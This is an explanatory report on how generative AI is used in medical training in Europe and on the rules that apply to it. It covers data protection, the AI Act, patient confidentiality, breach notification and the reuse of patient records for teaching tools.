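# Ethical oversight and data protection when generative AI is used in medical education in Europe

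## How is generative AI used in medical training, and which rules apply to it?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, speech or video in response to a request. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which powers chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In medicine, its users include trainees, meaning students in a health profession and qualified doctors still in supervised training. A school, usually a university, teaches trainees in classrooms and simulation rooms, then sends them on placement to learn by working with real patients in a hospital or practice. Medical training relied on patients' confidential information long before it involved any software.

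Trainees mostly started using chatbots on their own initiative, before their schools had policies on them. In Germany, 64 of 84 medical students (76.2%) had used ChatGPT for their studies, according to *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany* (November 2025). The sample is small, and another 231 students started the survey but did not finish it, so the true share could be much higher or lower. The evidence that use is growing is clearer. *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education* found that daily use among respondents on one programme rose from 13% of 123 in 2024 to 57% of 112 a year later. Surveys from before 2025 probably understate current use.

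### How a language model answers

Developers train an LLM by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a very large body of text and adjusting it to improve its predictions. *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*, a study of Bavarian university clinics, attributes the models' wide range of abilities to next-word prediction. When a trainee types a question, the model calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many products now search the web or a medical library first, which helps, but the model still composes the reply the same way. This process does not guarantee that each statement is checked against a fact.

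*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the errors persist in good models. The first is that when the training text contains no pattern that separates true statements from false ones, a model will produce some false ones. The second is that most tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always answers scores better than one that sometimes gives that response. Multiple-choice exams without negative marking reward medical students for guessing in the same way.

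A model's tone gives little warning that its answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the tested models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to questions that lacked necessary information stated an assumption or noted what was missing. A trainee who asks about a drug dose and forgets to mention the patient's kidney disease may well get a confident answer that doesn't account for it.

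A meta-analysis of 36 studies, reported in *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education* (Xie, Zhang and Xiao, 2026), found that LLMs answered an average of 72% of medical licensing questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92.8% on an American exam for trainees in radiation oncology. Xie and colleagues also cite a study in which scores fell by an average of 39.43% when the same knowledge was tested with free-text questions instead of multiple choice. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies with stronger ones. But high accuracy has a drawback for learners, because someone who has found thirty answers in a row to be correct has little reason to check the next one.

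### Five uses

Most trainees use generative AI as a private tutor. For *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, Alazzawi and Lam (2026) interviewed 15 students, all of whom frequently used ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising topics, clarifying difficult concepts and writing practice exam questions. Some schools have built a tutor into the course itself. Xie and colleagues describe a teaching assistant for anaesthesia theory, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, that improved short-term knowledge more than ordinary teaching alone. These uses need not involve patients, but they carry risks for trainees, whose questions leave a record of what they do not know on a company's servers, and for later patients, whose doctors may have learned something wrong or skipped the effort of learning it properly.

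A virtual patient is a simulated patient with whom a trainee practises. Schools have long hired actors to play patients, but actors cost money and cannot represent every age and background. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, describe a tool from the Bern University of Applied Sciences in which an LLM plays the patient while the trainee takes a medical history, the structured conversation about symptoms and past illness that opens most consultations. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* warns that such systems can produce false or irrelevant details. A simulated patient has to invent details, but a symptom that does not fit the disease can give the trainee a false picture of it. If the school wrote the case from a real person's record, that person has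 an interest in how it is used, and trainees may care who can read the transcripts of their early attempts.

AI may also help with feedback and marking. Xie and colleagues describe Sisu Athwala, an AI platform that gives students personal feedback on their exam performance. Students liked it, and expert mentors validated it. Marking is a bigger step, because a mark can decide whether somebody becomes a doctor, and the evidence for it is thinner. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Education* (Komasawa and Yokohira, 2025) lists grading among the tasks that AI could take over from teachers, but does not test this. Trainees need fair marks, and their future patients need those marks to be right, especially when they are passes.

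Trainees also use LLMs on their written work, including lecture notes, essays and reflective accounts, in which they describe an encounter with a patient and what they learned from it. The physiotherapy students reported far more use for brainstorming and polishing text in 2025 than in 2024. Few in either year reported generating new assignment text, though students have some reason to underreport this. *Usage raisonné de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Annweiler, Hazzan and colleagues, 2026) presents a national charter on generative AI in health students' academic work, which the deans of France's medical faculties drew up because they considered the matter pressing. Reflective accounts are especially sensitive. If a student pastes in a paragraph about a dying man's quarrel with his daughter and asks for better wording, the family would recognise the story at once even though it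 contains no name. The paragraph may also reveal a good deal about the student's own state of mind.

The last use is on clinical placements, with real patients. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, a survey of 49 American trainees, 19 used OpenEvidence, an AI platform where doctors can look up answers while seeing a patient. Tran, Hryciw and colleagues (2025) surveyed students in Ontario, Canada, for *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students*. Of those who answered on clinical uses, 41 (46.1%) had an AI generate differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The response rate was only 4.3%, and Tran and colleagues think they mostly heard from early adopters. LLMs can also draft notes, referral letters and discharge summaries. On a ward, the treatment of the patient whose details were entered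 often depends on the tool's output. European evidence on placements includes *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, a survey of 388 students in Grenoble.

Scholars have worried about some of these interests more than others. *Ethical considerations for teaching with artificial intelligence* (Itani, Gronseth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 articles on medical education and found that 74% discussed bias, 65% privacy and 37% informed consent. These percentages reflect what authors chose to write about and are weak evidence of how often harm occurs. Only about 29% of the articles were empirical, and the review stops in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

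### Four bodies of rules

Trainees often do not know the rules. In the American survey, 92% were unaware or unsure of their school's AI policy. A trainee in the European Union has to consider local policy and four overlapping bodies of rules above it.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It defines use broadly enough to include passing data on, so pasting a patient's history into a chatbot counts. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. A hospital that buys a drafting tool for its wards is normally the controller, with the software company as its processor. The controller must have a legal ground for each use, such as consent or a task in the public interest. The GDPR also prohibits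 the use of special-category data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include medical care and explicit consent but do not mention teaching by name, which causes schools a fair amount of difficulty.

Pseudonymised data lack direct identifiers such as names, but they are still personal data under the GDPR because someone could link them to a person using extra information. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. A description of the dying man's quarrel would probably not count as anonymous.

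The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems largely according to their purpose, whether or not they handle personal data. *Article 3* defines the two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells a virtual patient is therefore a provider, and the school that buys it is a deployer. A school that builds a tutor and launches it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. A student revising at home on a private account is probably neither.

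The AI Act allows high-risk AI systems only under strict requirements. The amended list of these systems, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes those intended to evaluate learning outcomes, so software that marks trainees will usually be high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the Act, left the education entry in place. However, the duties for these systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Other parts of the Act already bind schools, hospitals and suppliers. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which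 means knowing enough to use a system with an understanding of its abilities, limits and risks. Before the amendment, they had to ensure this literacy.

Under the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose. *Definition of medical devices*, from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, lists diagnosis, prognosis and treatment among those purposes. General-purpose software is not covered, even when it is used in a hospital. If a general chatbot and a diagnostic app gave a trainee the same answer about a rash, only the app's maker would have to meet the device rules.

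Professional secrecy is the oldest of the four. It forbids health workers to disclose what they learn about patients, and it comes mainly from national law and professional codes, which normally bind trainees on placement too. The GDPR relies on it by allowing health data to be used for diagnosis and care only under the responsibility of a professional, or another person, with a duty of secrecy. The GDPR does not apply to the data of dead people, but in many European countries a doctor's duty of secrecy continues after the patient dies.

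Two of the tools and habits described above come from London and Bern, which are outside the EU. Switzerland has its own data protection law. The British version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) keeps almost the same definitions of controller and processor.

Within the EU, the rules for a generative AI tool in medical training depend mostly on whether a real patient's information is entered into it and whether its output counts as an assessment of the trainee. The table shows how the rules usually apply to each use.

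| Use | GDPR | AI Act | Medical-device law | Professional secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Yes, for the trainee's own data | Yes, mostly light duties; high-risk if it evaluates the trainee to steer learning | No | Only if the trainee enters a real case |
| Virtual patient | Yes, for the trainee's conversations, and for the patient's data if the case comes from an identifiable person | Yes, mostly transparency; high-risk if it scores the trainee | Usually no | Only if the case comes from a real patient |
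| Feedback and marking | Yes | Yes, usually high-risk | No | Only if the marked work describes a real patient |
| Notes and reflective writing | Yes, often for both trainee and patient | Yes, light duties | No | Yes, if the text describes a real patient |
| Look-up or drafting on placement | Yes, once patient details go in | Yes; high-risk for some medical devices | Only if the maker intends a medical purpose | Yes, once patient details go in |

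## What happens when a trainee puts patient information into a chatbot?

Some trainees paste patients' details into chatbots. The clearest European figures on how many do so come from Grenoble, in south-eastern France. For *Health Professional Students’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, Sylvain Kotzki and colleagues emailed about 4,553 students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy, midwifery and physiotherapy between July and September 2025. Students were eligible if they were on placement or had finished one in the past 18 months. Of the 388 who completed the questionnaire, 204 (52.6%) had used generative AI on placement.

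Kotzki's team asked those 204 whether they had ever entered a patient's name, ID or address. Most (151) answered "never". Twelve had done so once, 22 a few times and three often. Another 11 thought it might have happened by accident, for instance when copying and pasting text. The paper combines the last four groups and reports 48 students, or 23.5% of users. Without the 11 who were unsure, the figure is 37, or 18.1%.

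Twice as many students, 96 (47.1%), had entered real medical content, and 20 of them did so often. The paper says the students perceived this content as anonymised, but the question covered real medical data "anonymized or not", so some of the 96 may have known that the patient was recognisable.

These percentages are a poor guide to European trainees in general. Only 8.5% of the invited students responded, and in medicine only 3.1%. More than half of the respondents were nursing students, and 33 of the 204 users were studying medicine. Students who like AI may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the figures. Students who had broken a rule may have ignored the email or ticked "never", which would lower them. It is unclear which effect was stronger. Still, at least 37 students at one university put a patient's name, ID or address into an AI tool.

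Among all 388 respondents, 339 (87.4%) agreed that generative AI could breach medical confidentiality, so ignorance of the danger does not explain why trainees enter patient information. But only 36 of the 359 who answered a question on regulation thought that its use on placement was regulated well enough, and few remembered a supervisor explaining their legal responsibilities. The tasks also matter, because a student who wants a letter shortened has to enter its text. Of the 204 users, 145 had translated or rephrased text and 78 had drafted documents for patients.

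No other European survey of trainees gives a figure comparable to Grenoble's, and Kotzki and colleagues knew of no earlier survey of AI use on placements. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* surveyed British family doctors about which tools they used and for which tasks, but these are qualified doctors, who usually have no school or supervisor overseeing them. There is other evidence that the problem extends beyond Grenoble. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received several breach reports about staff entering personal data into chatbots. One concerned an employee of a family doctors' practice who had entered patients' medical data against the practice's rules.

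### Where the note goes

Suppose a student on a geriatric ward in Lyon has to shorten a two-page admission note to half a page. She copies it from the hospital's record system and pastes it into ChatGPT, using her personal account.

The trainee's browser encrypts the text before sending it to OpenAI's servers. Anyone intercepting it on the network can't read it, but OpenAI can, because the model needs the unencrypted text. The servers save the note and the summary in her chat history, alongside her email address and her rough location, based on her internet connection. The history appears on every device where she has logged in. The hospital's own system will probably record that she opened the patient's file, but not where she sent the text.

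Chatbot companies keep the copy for different lengths of time. Under the terms of late 2025, OpenAI kept personal chats until the user deleted them, then erased them within 30 days unless it had to keep them longer for legal or security reasons. Google erased chats with its Gemini chatbot after 18 months unless the user chose another period. Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them and for 30 days if not. A court can override these terms. In May 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order lasted until September and did not cover OpenAI's enterprise and education products.

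Other people may read the note. Companies use software to scan conversations for abuse, and staff or contractors read some of them. In 2025, Google told Gemini users that it kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, detached from their accounts, and asked them not to enter anything confidential.

The company may also use the note to train its models. In late 2025 OpenAI trained its models on personal chats unless the user opted out, and Anthropic asked its users to choose whether to allow training on theirs. Deleting a chat does not undo training that has already happened, though it is disputed whether the trained model contains personal data in the legal sense. Companies often change these terms, so a student cannot rely on having read them a few years earlier.

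It also matters which country the note ends up in. The GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area only under certain conditions, usually a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately, or safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a ready-made contract that binds the recipient. For the United States, a 2023 decision covers companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who had challenged it, appealed.

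The student in Lyon has a contract with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, so the subsidiary normally exports the note and has to meet these conditions. Data stored in Europe can still be transferred outside Europe, for example when an engineer in California opens a file held in Frankfurt. DeepSeek raises harder problems because its privacy policy provided for storing users' data on servers in China, for which the Commission has made no adequacy decision. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and that June Berlin's commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google.

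Now suppose the hospital has bought an AI tool and the student pastes the same note there. The company is then the hospital's processor, under a contract that allows it to use the note only on the hospital's instructions. In late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not by default train their models on content from business and education customers. Administrators had more control over how long chats stayed on the servers, and OpenAI offered its enterprise and education customers storage in Europe. Company staff could still open a conversation in some cases, such as to investigate abuse. The main gain is that the hospital knows where the note is and can have it deleted.

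A university account does not necessarily give the same protection. The university may have bought its licence for essays and revision, and the hospital, which is the controller for the patient's record, may never have agreed to its use with patient data. Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, advises institutions to settle whether they are controller, processor or joint controller before they adopt a generative AI system. Its advice concerns administrative chatbots, but for a student on placement, both the university and the hospital need to settle this. Otherwise, a student who logs in with her university address may still be disclosing the hospital's data to an outsider.

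### Why removing the name is not enough

A patient may still be identifiable after a trainee deletes their name. In a town of 20,000 people, a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would have two patients on average. If a trainee at the local hospital asks a chatbot about "a man in his forties" with that disease, the description could identify him even without a name or date of birth.

Suppose the town has exactly two patients, and the disease is equally common in both sexes and in eight ten-year age bands. There are 16 combinations of sex and age band, so the chance that the other patient is also a man in his forties is one in 16. The description therefore fits only one person in the town 15 times out of 16. The number of patients varies between real towns, but this changes little. With four patients, the description would still fit only one of them about 82% of the time. With two patients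 and a disease that occurred in only two age bands, the chance that the second patient matched would rise to one in four.

The chatbot company may be able to work out the town even though the trainee did not mention it. The trainee may have registered with a university email address, used the hospital's internet connection, or asked about parking there in an earlier chat. In Grenoble, 87 of the 204 users had entered their own name or other identifiers at some point. Any of these details can narrow the location from a country to a town.

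Patients with common illnesses are easier to identify than they seem. Thousands of women in their seventies break a hip, but probably only one did so by falling off a ladder at the village fête. Clinical notes contain many such details because doctors record how an injury happened, what the patient does for a living and who looks after them at home. A colleague, a neighbour or a reader of the local paper can recognise the patient from these details.

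The details that make a chatbot's answer safer, such as a patient's kidney disease, are often those that make the patient recognisable. A trainee can avoid this problem by asking about the medicine instead of the patient, for example how to dose a given drug in adults with moderately reduced kidney function. This works for looking things up, but summarising a note requires the patient's details, so for that the trainee needs a tool that the hospital has approved.

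### When the note counts as personal data

A clinical note plainly relates to the patient, so whether the GDPR covers it depends on whether the note is anonymous. It is anonymous if nobody could identify the patient by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology involved. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which explains how it interprets this test.

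For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently, which does not require a name. It gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The man in his forties with the rare disease can likewise be distinguished by a combination of details.

The risk of identification has to be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero. The EDPB's list of people who might identify a patient includes partners, friends, colleagues, neighbours, rogue employees and criminals, if they might get hold of the data or supply the missing information. A web search counts as a means of identification. The EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to look, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. A company's contractual promise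 not to identify anyone carries less weight than a legal ban.

The draft offers three checks, and data that pass all of them are safely anonymous. A pasted note will usually struggle with each:

- *No Record Isolation*: the data contain no combination of details that belongs to one person only. The longer the record, the likelier it is to be unique, and an admission note is long.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can match the record to another one about the same person. A note on a motorway accident may match a newspaper report.
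- *No Inference*: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. A list of drugs can reveal that a patient has HIV even if the diagnosis is missing.

Data that fail a check may still prove to be anonymous on closer examination. The guidelines are also provisional, and the consultation on them ends on 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The firm expects AI, and especially AI agents, to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, so a note that is anonymous today may not be in a few years.

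### Personal for the hospital, anonymous for the company?

Could the same note be personal data for the hospital but not for the chatbot company? The EU's highest court considered a similar question in 2025, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a decision about compensation, and had passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them.

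In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. First, a person's opinions are closely linked to that person, so a comment relates to its author without further analysis. Second, pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because a recipient without the key may be truly unable to identify anybody. Third, the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the controller knows when it collects the data, regardless of what the recipient could work out later.

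The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. A trainee who types "Patient A" instead of a name has met the patient, who remains identifiable to her and to the hospital. Despite the second finding, the hospital therefore keeps all its duties, including the duty to tell patients who receives their data. The first finding matters for reflective accounts, because a paragraph about how a student felt at a deathbed is her own personal data and possibly the patient's too.

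Whether the chatbot company must treat the note as personal data depends on the account. If the company is the hospital's processor, the EDPB would assess the note from the hospital's perspective, and the company would have to treat it as personal data even if its own staff could never identify the patient. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* calls this "striking", because SRB itself concerned data shared with a processor, although the Court could not take that into account. On a personal account, the company acts for its own purposes, so the test is whether it could identify the patient itself. A company that holds the student's account details and runs a model that can search the web will find it hard to argue that it could never identify the man with the rare disease.

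The EDPB's separate guidelines on pseudonymisation predate the judgment. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *What's in a name?* (2025), they require whoever pseudonymises data to keep the identifying information separately and securely. A trainee who writes "Patient A" with the ward list next to the keyboard does not meet that standard. Three of the guidelines' ten worked examples concern medical data used for something other than direct care, as in most teaching. The guidelines were still a consultation draft in February 2026. That month, the EDPB reported on a meeting with 115 participants about how the GDPR applies after the ruling, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

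### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative approach into the GDPR. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act. Under the wording quoted in the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that this went further than the Court had and would narrow the GDPR's scope.

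The change would have done little for trainees and hospitals, who can nearly always identify their own patients, but it could have mattered a good deal for patients. If a chatbot company could show that it was unable to identify the people in pasted notes, it would have owed them no duties under the GDPR for those notes, and a patient could not have relied on the GDPR to demand deletion.

The member states have rejected the idea. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position then, and negotiations between the institutions could not start until it did, so the existing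 definition still applies.

### What must follow a disclosure

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A student who enters a patient's note into a private chatbot account will usually cause such a breach, even if no one at the company reads the note.

The controller has to deal with the breach, and for a note from the hospital's records the controller is normally the hospital. A trainee on placement works under the hospital's authority, so the hospital is responsible if she pastes the note to finish a task for the ward. EDPB guidance treats an employee who takes an employer's data for their own purposes as a controller, and a student who copies the note for an essay could also become one. If the school set the essay and told students to use a particular tool, it may share responsibility. In all these cases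 the hospital remains responsible for losing control of a record it had a duty to protect. The trainee may also have broken professional secrecy.

The trainee's actions in the first hour matter more than any of these distinctions. She should tell her supervisor or the hospital's data protection officer, who advises on GDPR compliance and monitors it. She should also write down what she entered, when, and in which account before she deletes the chat and turns off the setting that allows the model to be trained on her chats. If she deletes the chat without telling anyone, the hospital loses its best evidence of what was disclosed. Trainees are more likely to do this if their school threatens automatic expulsion for any disclosure.

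The hospital must notify the national data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The EDPB's guidance takes "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, but it is safest to assume that the 72 hours begin when a supervisor receives a report. The notice describes what happened, roughly how many people and records are affected, the likely consequences and the steps taken. The hospital can send missing details later, but it must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. It need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must keep a record of every breach.

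The hospital decides separately whether to tell the patient, and the threshold is higher. It must tell them without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. The message has to explain in plain language what happened, what may follow, what the hospital is doing about it and whom to contact. There are exceptions, for instance if the hospital has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise.

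The table applies these thresholds to five invented cases. A data protection officer could reasonably disagree about the middle ones.

| What the trainee did | Notify the authority? | Tell the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how to dose a drug in kidney disease, with no patient described | No, because there are no personal data | No |
| Summarised an unnamed note on a routine chest infection in a personal account with training switched off, and reported it the same day | Probably not, but the hospital records the incident and its reasoning | Probably not |
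| Described the man with the rare disease, from a small town, in a personal account | Probably | Depends on how sensitive the details are and on whether the company deletes them |
| Pasted a named discharge letter that mentions HIV into a personal account with training switched on | Yes | Probably |
| Pasted the same letter into the hospital's approved tool, for a task that the hospital allows | No, because there is no unauthorised disclosure | No separate notice, but the hospital's general privacy information should cover the tool |

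The third and fourth cases are difficult because the hospital can rarely find out whether anyone has read the note, as a technology company is unlikely to tell it whether a contractor opened a particular chat. A hospital might argue that a message about an invisible and perhaps harmless event will only frighten the patient. But the patient may know of a danger that the hospital does not, such as a former partner who works for the company. Patients also cannot ask for deletion if they have not been told what happened. Students seem to favour openness. In Grenoble, 248 of the 331 who answered (74.9%) thought that patients should know when AI is used in their care, although the question did not concern breaches.

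A later leak elsewhere can also make a patient identifiable from a disclosed case description that the hospital had judged anonymous. The EDPB then expects the organisation that suffered the leak to work out its role and whether it has to notify.

The Digital Omnibus would loosen these duties too. The Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority only for breaches likely to result in a high risk, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. It also proposed a single reporting point for the whole EU, but White reports that the member states prefer one in each country. Under the Commission's version, a hospital could have recorded many disclosures like the one about the man with the rare disease internally, without notifying the authority. For now, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold remain in force.

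## When may patient records be used to teach, or to build a teaching tool?

A school that plans to reuse patient records can choose the tool, sign contracts and tell patients in advance, unlike a trainee who pastes a note into a private chatbot, usually without the hospital's knowledge. The school still needs legal grounds, and these depend on what it does with the records.

A teacher can show trainees a real case or give records to an existing AI tool that writes practice cases from them. A developer can also train a model on the records, which changes the model itself. Mistakes get harder to undo in that order. Deleting a slide of a case takes a minute, but the only sure way to remove one patient's record from a trained model is to retrain it without that record.

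### The two legal grounds

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Public hospitals and universities mostly rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest that EU or national law gives them. A private company is more likely to claim a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which public authorities cannot use for their official tasks. Either can ask for consent under Article 6(1)(a).

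Health data also need an exception under Article 9. For a discharge letter, this applies to the whole text, including the line about the patient's job. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the Article 9 prohibition. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this point to AI models.

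Four of the exceptions could cover teaching, though none fits it well:

| Exception | Where it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent, Article 9(2)(a) | A few patients whom the teacher can ask | Thousands of old records, or patients who cannot decide for themselves |
| Care and the management of health services, Article 9(2)(h) | A trainee who helps to treat the patient | A lecture or practice case for trainees who will never meet the patient |
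| Substantial public interest, Article 9(2)(g) | Countries whose law provides for teaching with patient data and sets safeguards | Countries without such a law |
| Scientific research and statistics, Article 9(2)(j) | A real study with a basis in EU or national law | An ordinary course, or a product with no research question |

A hospital collects records to treat people, and Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR forbids any later use that is incompatible with that purpose. The GDPR presumes that scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest are compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards, but this presumption does not cover teaching. Without consent or a specific law, a hospital has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4): the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, their sensitivity, the possible consequences for the patient, and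 the safeguards.

A consultant who discusses a pseudonymised case with six students on the same ward, all under a duty of secrecy, has a good argument that this use is compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. Teaching hospitals have long worked this way, and their patients can reasonably expect it. The argument is much weaker for a recorded lecture that 400 students can download. Even where teaching is compatible, the safer reading of the GDPR is that the hospital still needs an Article 9 exception.

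Some schools will be tempted to call their project research so that the presumption applies. In April 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on what counts as scientific research and when the presumption applies, according to Matheson's *EDPB publishes Draft Guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research* (2026). Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the guidelines do not cover other EU and national laws on health data. A school whose project meets the EDPB's definition of research could therefore still break a national rule on medical records.

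### Showing a case, or having a tool rewrite it

A trainee may read the record of a patient she is helping to treat on the same legal grounds as the rest of the team, which are the hospital's public task and the exception for care. A classroom case is different because the audience has no part in the patient's treatment. The simplest solution is to anonymise the case.

Whether a case is anonymous depends on who will see it. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB cites *OC v Commission*, in which the Court of Justice considered whether a press release contained personal data. Since the release was meant for journalists, the assessment had to consider what an investigative journalist could find out. A teaching case calls for the same approach. Students in another country have almost no chance of recognising a patient whom students at the local hospital may have met.

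The guidelines also discuss a hospital that sends record excerpts, which do not identify anyone by themselves, to an independent research institute. The EDPB would judge from the institute's perspective whether the excerpts are personal data when the institute holds them. A medical school could try to rely on this, but few are so separate from their teaching hospital. Professors often work at both, and students move between them.

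If an AI tool writes the teaching case from the record, the purpose is still teaching, so the hospital needs the same two grounds. It also needs a processor contract with the tool's supplier, as it would for a tool on the wards. Under Article 5(1)(c), it must enter only the data that the purpose requires. For a case on heart failure, an age band, the main symptoms and the course of the illness are probably enough.

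An LLM asked to disguise a letter may change the name and the town but keep a detail that could identify the patient, such as a fall from a ladder at the village fête. Someone who has read the letter should also check the output against it. This is a good reason for the hospital to do the rewriting, so that only finished, anonymous cases reach the school.

### Consent and what patients must be told

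Patients often agree to let a student sit in on a consultation. Asking them is good manners and sometimes a legal requirement, but their agreement is not consent under the GDPR for the hospital to reuse their records. For that, the patient must freely agree to a specific use after receiving clear information, and for health data the agreement must be explicit. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

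These conditions are hard to meet on a ward. Someone waiting for an operation may worry that a refusal will affect their care, and under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. If a patient withdraws consent, a slide is simple to remove, but a model might have to be retrained. Many patients, such as those with advanced dementia, cannot consent. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would skew a large collection of cases. If a letter about a patient mentions his daughter's depression, it also contains her health data, and he cannot consent on her behalf.

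Consent works best for a few cases that cannot be anonymised, such as a filmed interview with someone who has a rare disease.

Patients have a right to information even if the hospital relies on another legal ground. Under Article 13, the hospital must tell them why it uses their data, on what legal basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights patients have. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, Article 13(3) requires it to tell patients first. Article 13 exempts the hospital only where patients already have the information. If a hospital's 2022 leaflet mentioned only treatment, it must therefore inform patients before using that year's letters as teaching material.

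A school that gets the letters from the hospital must itself inform patients under Article 14, normally within a month at the latest. The EDPB interprets the exception for disproportionate effort strictly. Patients can also object under Article 21 where the legal basis is a public task or a legitimate interest.

A usable notice might read: "We use some discharge letters to write practice cases for medical students. An AI tool helps us do this, and its supplier may not use your letter for anything else. If you do not want us to use yours, tell us." A real notice would also give the supplier's name and a contact address.

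### When the model itself is personal data

A developer can fine-tune an existing LLM to write like a hospital doctor by continuing its training on a smaller collection of texts, such as discharge letters. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model can sometimes reproduce passages from the letters, even though it does not store them as files.

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB answered that this depends on the model, and that authorities must examine each claim of anonymity. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about any person in its training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. This assessment must cover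 all means reasonably likely to be used.

Some models fail this test by design, such as the EDPB's example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. A virtual patient that speaks in a real patient's voice would be personal data for the same reason.

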